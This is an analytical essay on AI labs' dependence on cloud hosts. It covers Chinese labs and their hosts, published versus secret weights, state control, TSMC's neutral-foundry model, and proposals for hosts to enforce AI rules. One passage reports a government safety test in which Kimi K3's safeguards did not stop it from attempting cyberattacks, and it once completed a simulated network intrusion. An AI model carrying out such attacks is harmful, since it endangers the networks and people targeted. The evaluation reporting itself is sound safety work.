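StepFun, a Shanghai lab that a former Microsoft executive founded in 2023, has disclosed less. Tencent and Shanghai government-owned funds have invested in it. Tencent may also be its host, but an investment alone is weak evidence of that. Tencent also owned 2.6% of MiniMax in December 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*. Alibaba owned far more of MiniMax and was a much larger supplier to it than Tencent's stake would suggest Tencent was.

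Baidu's cloud matters here mainly because, like Tencent's, it runs models whose weights other labs have published. Baidu isn't known to be the main host of any of the five labs.

### DeepSeek's own cluster

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months. As far as is known, DeepSeek and High-Flyer controlled these machines, so no cloud company could have stopped the training or copied the unfinished model.

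DeepSeek owns its machines, but it ran short of servers when R1 became popular in early 2025 and temporarily stopped accepting new payments from developers. Later in February, it was using at most 278 servers, with about 2,200 chips, to serve its models worldwide.

Other companies met much of the demand for DeepSeek's R1. Within weeks of its release, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and China's three state-owned telecom operators all offered it on their clouds. They could download the weights, and the licence let them sell the service without paying DeepSeek. A lab that kept its weights secret would have had to negotiate a paid agreement with each cloud first.

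It is less clear which machines DeepSeek uses in late 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek still trained its models in China and had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export controls, while Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centers to get access to Nvidia chips. Earlier that year, an American official had accused DeepSeek of trying to use shell companies in the region to evade the controls. If it succeeded, some of its computing may take place in another company's data center.

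### What changes when a lab publishes its weights

Publication affects a host's powers very unevenly:

| Host's power | If the lab keeps its weights secret | If the lab publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Readable access | The host could copy a product that it can't get elsewhere | The host can download the same file as everyone else |
| Licence | The host needs the lab's permission to use the model | The published licence gives anyone permission, within its terms |
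| Cut-off | The model is available only where the lab has other machines | Other hosts can keep running the model, but the lab loses its own sales and research capacity |

Even when a lab publishes its weights, a host may have secrets worth stealing. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27, so for at least 11 days a host had a copy that the public didn't. If the lab trains on the host's cluster, the machines also hold data, code and logs that outsiders lack when they try to rebuild the model.

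Labs don't always publish the weights of all their models. MiniMax published those of its M1 language model but not those of its video model, Hailuo-02. The company's Hailuo video service brought in about a third of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025.

Moonshot published the full weights of K3 under its own licence, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Sacra reports that Moonshot also wants cloud companies that sell K3 to share the revenue. A lab that keeps its weights secret can withhold its next model from a host that won't pay. Moonshot could sue such a host or delay publishing its next model's weights, but the host would already have K3. Suing Alibaba would also be awkward, because Alibaba owns part of Moonshot and supplies many of its chips.

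Governments also have less to gain from going through a host, because a host can remove a dangerous published model from its own machines but can't recall the copies others have downloaded. British and American government institutes tested K3's hacking ability and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

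### Kimi K3 still needs someone's machines

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The published file takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). Few people own enough chips to run a model of that size.

Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 AI chips with very fast connections between them. According to Hyperstack, Moonshot's reason is that larger groups of well-connected chips run the model more efficiently. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, made up largely of small sub-networks called experts. It uses only a few experts, and less than 4% of its parameters, for each word fragment. Chips are most efficient when they apply the same weights to many users' requests together. With more chips, each one holds fewer experts and has more memory left for users' conversations, so the group can serve enough people at once to keep every expert busy.

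The model also runs on far fewer chips. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the project behind vLLM, a popular program for serving models, calls eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs the easiest way to run it. AMD confirmed that eight of its chips work, though it wasn't aiming for the highest speed. Eight such chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights and some conversations. Northflank (2026) notes that Moonshot has published no minimum.

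The 64-chip recommendation is therefore for running K3 cheaply for many users. In early 2025, DeepSeek similarly spread R1 over groups of 144 chips to generate answers, although 16 chips could have held the model.

Sixty-four chips would cost about $3 million a year, and eight about $370,000, at the roughly $5.30 per chip per hour that Anthropic paid SpaceX under their June terms. A large company could afford either, but most users will buy access from a host. It would take at least 20 of the older 80-gigabyte chips just to hold the weights.

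Published weights make it easier for users to replace any single host. Besides the big clouds, they can use companies such as SiliconFlow, a Beijing firm that provides access to AI models and applied to list in Hong Kong in 2026. Replacing a host is harder for the lab, because it needs one with enough chips to train its next model.

### How chip shortages strengthen a host

If Alibaba took back the 20,000 chips that Moonshot rents, Moonshot's customers could still use Kimi K3 through other companies. But they would pay those companies instead, and Moonshot would lose a large part of the computing it needs to earn money and develop a successor.

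Anthropic could reduce a computing shortage in 2026 by renting a whole data center from SpaceX, but Moonshot would have fewer options. Reuters describes access to computing as a key constraint for Chinese companies because of US controls on Nvidia's advanced chips. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main alternative, but a lab has to adapt its software to them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for serving.

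Chinese chips have since become a more realistic option. In January 2026 Zhipu announced that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Training an image model is much easier than training a model the size of K3, though, so a lab that suddenly lost its Nvidia chips could probably move its serving to Huawei long before its most demanding training.

Alibaba has good reasons not to cut off Moonshot, because doing so would damage Alibaba's own investment and frighten other labs on its cloud. It could favour itself more quietly by giving new chips to Qwen first. The labs would find that hard to prove, and there is no public evidence that Alibaba has done it.

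### What the Chinese state can direct

China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom all run large clouds and develop their own AI models. The state controls all three companies and appoints their top managers, so it is in effect the host of any lab that runs on their clouds. When the three companies adopted DeepSeek's models in 2025, they gained custody of copies of the weights but no control over DeepSeek's own machines.

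Local governments have also helped fund computing centers and issued vouchers that AI companies can spend on processing power. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers in July 2025. Like Alibaba's credits, vouchers can influence which machines a lab uses, because officials decide where the lab may spend them. State funds have also bought shares in Zhipu and StepFun.

The state has more direct influence over chips. According to press reports in November 2025, officials told data centers that receive state money to use only Chinese AI chips, and told early-stage projects to remove foreign ones. The Financial Times had reported in August that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train on Ascend. These accounts rely on anonymous sources and the government published no such order, but several of them are consistent with one another.

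Published laws set out some of the Chinese state's powers. Under rules in force since August 2023, many AI services need a security assessment before opening to the Chinese public. Regulators can inspect a service, ask about its training data and algorithms, and in serious cases order it to suspend operations. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. An agency could probably use this law to demand a lab's weights from its host, although the law doesn't mention weights.

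An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI. The article commits the government to supporting computing infrastructure and strengthening safety supervision, but it doesn't specify where labs must run their models. The reported restrictions on chips in state-funded data centers affect that choice more.

The Chinese government might order Alibaba to cut off Moonshot, or might pool several clouds' chips for one favoured lab, but this is conjecture, and no such case is publicly known. Alibaba would probably find it hard to refuse such an order, since it has been through a long regulatory crackdown that began in 2020. A Chinese lab would also have much less chance than Anthropic of challenging a national security order in court.

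The Chinese government could usually go to the lab directly, as the US government did in June 2026 when it restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. With a model like K3, the timing of the order would matter more than which company received it. Before publication, the Chinese government could keep the weights inside China by telling the lab not to release them. After publication, foreign hosts would still have their copies even if it shut down every copy on Chinese clouds.

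## TSMC: whether a neutral chip foundry is a model for AI hosting

Chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple also depend on other companies' machines, because they own no factories that could make their chips. They send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which therefore holds some of its customers' most valuable files and could cripple a customer by refusing to serve it. TSMC promises never to sell chips of its own design, so it has little reason to copy a customer's design or to help one customer beat another. A host with no AI models of its own could similarly promise labs that it will never sell any.

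### How a foundry works

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The customer's engineers write code that describes what the chip should do, and software turns the code into a layout, a drawing of billions of transistors and the wires between them. The foundry uses the layout to make masks, plates that each carry one layer of the pattern. It then projects the layers one after another onto a disc of silicon. This takes about three months or more for an advanced chip. The customer then sells the chips under its own name.

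A chip's layout is a bit like a model's finished weights. A foundry could use the layout to make more copies of the chip, but the customer normally keeps the design code and tests, which engineers would need to develop the next version.

TSMC opened in 1987 and promised from the start never to compete with its customers. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says it has never designed or sold a chip under its own name. That year it made 12,682 products for 534 customers. It estimates its share of the foundry business at 40%, up from 34% in 2024. It defines that business broadly, to include packaging, testing and companies such as Intel that make their own chips.

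### Why customers believe TSMC

TSMC would lose a lot if it broke its promise and started selling a competing chip. Its two largest customers accounted for 19% and 17% of its 2025 revenue, TSMC reports, and they and its other customers would look for another manufacturer. Yang Guang-lei, a former research director at TSMC, points out that a foundry has no stake in whether Nvidia or AMD wins, because both are its customers (Park, 2026, *Samsung foundry must spin off to succeed, former TSMC executive says*).

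TSMC's rules allow only authorised staff to see a given customer's data, and the company also lets outsiders check how it protects designs. According to TSMC's *Information Security*, it has held ISO 27001, a common international security certificate, since 2008, and assessors return every year. By February 2024, Germany's information security agency had certified ten TSMC factories to make high-security chips. In 2023, 21 customers had TSMC fill in security questionnaires, and six carried out fuller reviews.

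Courts in Taiwan can punish leaks severely, as a recent case shows. Chen Li-ming, an engineer, left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking equipment. From August 2023, he got former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops so that he could photograph the screens, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). Another engineer, who was not authorised to enter the database, used an unsuspecting colleague's login and photographed files for about a year. The files included details of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, the most advanced it has in production. Chen wanted to help Tokyo Electron win orders from TSMC.

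In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison, the engineer with the borrowed login to six, and two others to three and two. The court also fined Tokyo Electron about $4.8 million, though the company stressed that the judges had found no organisational involvement, Newsday reported. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected appeals by the two defendants with the longest sentences on July 30, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

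Sentences like these should deter engineers tempted to leak. But the stolen secrets belonged to TSMC, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if an engineer leaked a customer's design, and no evidence of what would happen if TSMC itself misused one. The judges relied partly on Taiwan's national security law, which protects technology the state considers vital. An American lab's weights on a host's machines might not get the same protection.

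Nobody could steal a large model by photographing a screen. If the screen shows 5,000 characters at a time, a thief would need at least 200 million photographs to copy a terabyte of weights. But a few hundred photographs might capture the main points of a training recipe, which a lab's engineers have to be able to read.

### Samsung and Intel

Samsung runs a foundry but also designs its own Exynos phone processors and sells phones. Daum's *Spinoff or stay?* describes this as a conflict of interest that has long weighed on the business. An industry executive told The Korea Times (2024) that TSMC had become the most trusted foundry because of its policy of not competing with clients. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, often says "We do not compete with our customers," which The Asia Business Daily's *Baseless Rumors of 'Samsung Foundry' Spin-off* takes as a dig at Samsung.

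Apple is the best-known customer to have left Samsung, which made the iPhone's processors for years while the two companies competed in phones and fought each other in court. Apple began moving to TSMC with its 2014 phones and finished with its 2016 models, so the change took about two years even for one of the world's richest companies.

Some analysts, including some at Samsung's own investment arm, have suggested that Samsung spin off its foundry to win chip designers' trust. *Samsung pours cold water on foundry split suggestion* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that Samsung's chairman refused, and adds that the foundry would be very vulnerable without its parent's money.

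The conflict of interest probably explains only part of Samsung's trouble. Yang thinks Samsung's technology is good enough and also blames its culture, because the company is used to selling its own products, not serving clients. He has worked for TSMC and advised Intel's foundry, so he isn't a neutral judge. Samsung's factories have also had problems with yield, the share of chips that work. In 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung. Tesla doesn't sell phones, so it had less to fear from Samsung than Apple did.

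Intel reported $17.8 billion of foundry revenue for 2025, but nearly all of it came from Intel's own product divisions, and the foundry still loses money. Outside customers have recently become more interested. Intel's finance chief said in December 2026 that some were considering buying shares in the company (EconoTimes, *Intel CFO Says Foundry Clients Are Considering Equity Investments*, 2026). These customers want to secure future capacity and may pay in advance instead of buying shares (Shilov, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*, 2026).

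Yang says chipmaking capacity is now far below demand, which would explain the interest in Intel. Customers seem to care about neutrality when they have a choice of suppliers, and less when they can't get enough chips. Anthropic similarly put capacity ahead of neutrality when it rented Colossus from SpaceX.

### How AI hosting differs

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all make models that compete with those of the labs they host, which makes them much more like Samsung than TSMC. Oracle and CoreWeave are closer to TSMC because they sell no frontier models of their own, though CoreWeave owns Weights & Biases, whose software many AI companies use to record their training experiments.

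A host can also be partial without making models. Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft has one in OpenAI, so each would profit if the lab it invested in beat the others. Labs can have stakes in hosts too. CoreWeave gave OpenAI $350 million of shares as part of their first contract, and it also hosts Anthropic. Similarly, if some of Intel's customers buy shares in Intel, its other customers may wonder whether those shareholders will get chips first.

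Misusing a customer's secrets is also much easier for a host than for a foundry. Most thieves would need a foundry to make chips from a stolen design, and would have to redo much of the layout if they didn't use the original foundry. TSMC has the right factory, but it would need months to make the chips and would then have to sell them. The customer could buy one, take it apart and compare it with its own. A host that can read the weights could start running the model within minutes and use it only for its own research. The lab might never find out, so a host's promise needs stronger proof than TSMC's.

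Cut-offs also take effect at different speeds. If TSMC stopped making Nvidia's chips, the millions already sold would keep working. By contrast, a lab loses the use of a host's machines as soon as the host shuts it out.

TSMC also depends entirely on its customers, whereas Anthropic's payments are a small share of Amazon's and Google's revenue. Neither company would be in serious danger if Anthropic left. The fear of losing other cloud customers probably restrains them more than the fear of losing Anthropic.

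### What neutrality does not prevent

TSMC's neutrality gave Huawei no protection against the US government. Huawei accounted for about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019. In May 2020 the United States barred foundries that use American equipment from making Huawei's chips without a licence. TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, and shipments ended that September. A neutral AI host would have to obey a similar restriction, and most large hosts are American.

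Customers can also come to depend too much on a neutral supplier. TSMC makes AI chips for Nvidia and AMD, as well as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic runs Claude on all four kinds, which protects it if one cloud company or chip designer fails, but not if an earthquake or a war stops TSMC's factories in Taiwan. TSMC's reputation for not competing with its customers helped create this dependence, because companies that would never have shared a rival's factory were happy to share TSMC's.

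If one host became as trusted as TSMC, several leading labs might move most of their work there. They would not have to fear a rival's engineers, but a single bankruptcy, break-in or government order could affect them all.

### What a neutral host would have to promise

A lab would want several promises in its contract, and some way to check each one. The notice periods in the table for Amazon, Google and Microsoft come from their standard contracts, because their contracts with labs are mostly secret.

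| Promise | How a lab could check it | Which hosts offer it |
|---|---|---|
| No rival models, and no large stake in any lab | Mostly from public information; a penalty in the contract would make the promise costly to break | Oracle and CoreWeave come closest, but neither is known to have promised this for the future |
| Separate staff and systems for each lab | Outside audits, and access logs that the lab can read | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave have outside security audits |
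| Keys held by the lab | The lab runs its own key server and uses confidential computing | Amazon, Google and Oracle let customers keep the keys to stored data elsewhere; protection for running models varies |
| Long notice | Contract terms | SpaceX gives Anthropic 90 days; Microsoft usually gives 60 days, Amazon and Google 30 |
| No preference in a shortage | Audited records of orders and deliveries | None publicly |

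The audits mostly test whether a host protects its customers from hackers and careless or dishonest employees. A lab also needs evidence that the host's executives couldn't order a theft. To provide it, auditors would have to examine who can change the security system itself, which few hosts would welcome.

Anthropic arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so notice of a year or more would give a lab a fair chance of replacing lost capacity. SpaceX's 90-day notice period is at most a quarter of that.

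A simple rule for shortages could be to divide the available chips in proportion to what each party wanted. If a lab ordered 100,000 chips and the host wanted 50,000 for its own models, but only 120,000 arrived, the lab would get 80,000 and the host would keep 40,000. A host that competes with the lab would be tempted to keep all 50,000 and blame a supplier, so the lab would need an auditor who could also see the host's own orders. TSMC isn't known to publish such a rule. It has no chips of its own to favour, but a foundry can still serve its largest customers first.

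A promise from CoreWeave might also last only as long as CoreWeave stays independent. TSMC has kept its word for almost 40 years and earns enough to pay for most of its factories. CoreWeave has far more debt, and a company with its own models could buy it. The contract would therefore need to bind any new owner, or at least let the lab leave without paying the rest of its minimum commitment.

A large cloud company could become neutral by giving up its models. Samsung Biologics, which makes drugs for other companies, announced in 2025 that it would spin off the subsidiary that developed competing drugs, because customers worried about the conflict of interest. Amazon could do the same with its Nova models and sell its shares in Anthropic. Its cloud business is very profitable, so it wouldn't face the money problems that van Gerven expects for an independent Samsung foundry. But Amazon has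 gained a great deal from its stake in Anthropic and has shown no sign of wanting to sell it. Google is even less likely to give up Gemini.

### Hosts as enforcers

Heim and colleagues want hosts to do much more than rent out computing power neutrally. Hosts would protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify that customers follow the rules, and restrict those that don't. A host might refuse to serve a developer that lacked a required licence, or disable a model that was spreading like a computer worm. They compare these duties to those of airlines, which check passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding, and of banks, which have to help stop money laundering.

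An earlier paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), covers the first step in more detail. It proposes that US hosts verify the identity of any customer that uses more than a set amount of computing power, and report high-risk customers to the government. Hosts could work out a customer's usage from its bills. If a customer runs 100,000 H100 chips for 30 days, the host charges it for 72 million chip-hours, or about 10^26 operations at a realistic 400 trillion operations per second per chip.

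Egan and Heim also see cloud computing as easier to control than exported chips. Once a chip has left the country, the government can't take it back or limit its use, but a host can restrict or stop a customer's access at any time. Regulators can make use of this power, which is also why hosts are a danger to labs.

A fixed threshold would miss a growing number of powerful models, because better algorithms let labs reach the same capability with less computing power. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold for developers at 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that figure. Egan and Heim expected this problem and wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly.

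### Where neutrality and enforcement conflict

A host that has to check on its customers will learn more about them, and most large hosts compete with the labs they would check. Amazon reportedly contributed to the export-control order of June 2026 by taking evidence against a competitor's model to the White House, which shows how awkward this can be. Heim and colleagues expect their proposal to have little effect on competition because it would cover only the largest hosts and workloads. But the largest hosts are the ones with their own models, so the narrow scope doesn't solve the problem.

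The rules would also affect some labs more than others. Outside companies would monitor OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google, Meta and SpaceX mostly run their models on their own machines. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover in-house computing too, but Google would then be enforcing them against itself. A regulator would probably have to inspect such companies directly.

A lab that uses several hosts could do one stage of training at Amazon and the next at Google, and stay below the threshold at both. Egan and Heim want hosts to work together to prevent this, and ask the government to explain what antitrust law lets them share. If hosts compared records, Google could learn how much computing power Anthropic uses at Amazon. Hosts could avoid this by reporting only to the regulator, which would add up each lab's total.

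Encryption makes some checks harder. A host can count chip-hours without seeing the weights, but it can't tell whether a lab ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues hope confidential computing can eventually help. An enclave could run the test on the encrypted model and produce a signed result for the regulator without revealing the weights to the host. This would need further research, and the enclave would have to resist tampering by the lab as well as the host.

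A host also can't restrict a model as precisely as its developer can. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five ways a developer can respond when a model proves dangerous after release: block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, ban some uses or shut the model down. In one of the paper's examples, a lab limits requests from most customers but exempts emergency services. A host that only rents out machines can't tell those customers apart, so if it acted against the model, it would cut off emergency services too.

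O'Brien and colleagues therefore want labs to keep control of access to their models, and to take particular care when a partner holds the weights. Under Microsoft's licence, for example, if OpenAI found a serious danger in a model and withdrew it from ChatGPT, Microsoft could still have a working copy in its own products and would have to withdraw it separately.

These conflicts don't rule out a host that is both neutral and law-abiding. TSMC has to enforce US export controls against some of its customers. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which had apparently reached Huawei through another Chinese company. In January 2025 the US government told foundries to presume that advanced chips were restricted unless the customer or the chip met certain conditions. TSMC has to investigate its customers to comply, but it still has no product of its own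 that would sell better if it turned one away.

A hosting contract could follow the same principle. The host would give up the right to suspend a lab for its own commercial reasons but would still obey a binding government order. It would send the lab a copy of the order at once so that the lab could challenge it in court. In an emergency, the host could act before receiving an order, but a regulator would have to confirm the decision within, say, three days. The host would have to apply the same rules to any models of its own. Amazon's standard terms are a poor fit because they let it close an account at a government's request, even without a binding order.

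### What US and EU law asks of hosts

US law has moved away from what Heim and colleagues proposed. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make hosts verify foreign customers and report those that trained certain powerful models. The department published draft rules in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the rules were final. Hosts still have to obey sanctions and report child sexual abuse material that they find. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned hosts that they may need a licence to serve a customer in China or certain other countries if they know the customer will train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

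California came closest to making hosts act as enforcers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down those customers' machines promptly. An earlier version combined enforcement with a form of neutrality by also requiring uniform public prices and banning unlawful discrimination in access. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

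The European Union's AI Act puts most of the responsibility on labs. A lab with a very capable general-purpose model must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, so it needs security promises from its hosts. The European Commission can tell the lab to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act doesn't require hosts to check who trains on their machines, but a separate law, NIS2, requires cloud and data-center companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents.

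The EU's Digital Markets Act could also require some neutrality. A company that the European Commission names as a "gatekeeper" for cloud services must not use its business customers' non-public data to compete with them. That would forbid such a host from using what it learns about a lab's workloads to improve its own models. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to name Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for cloud computing, but it did not open one into Google's cloud.
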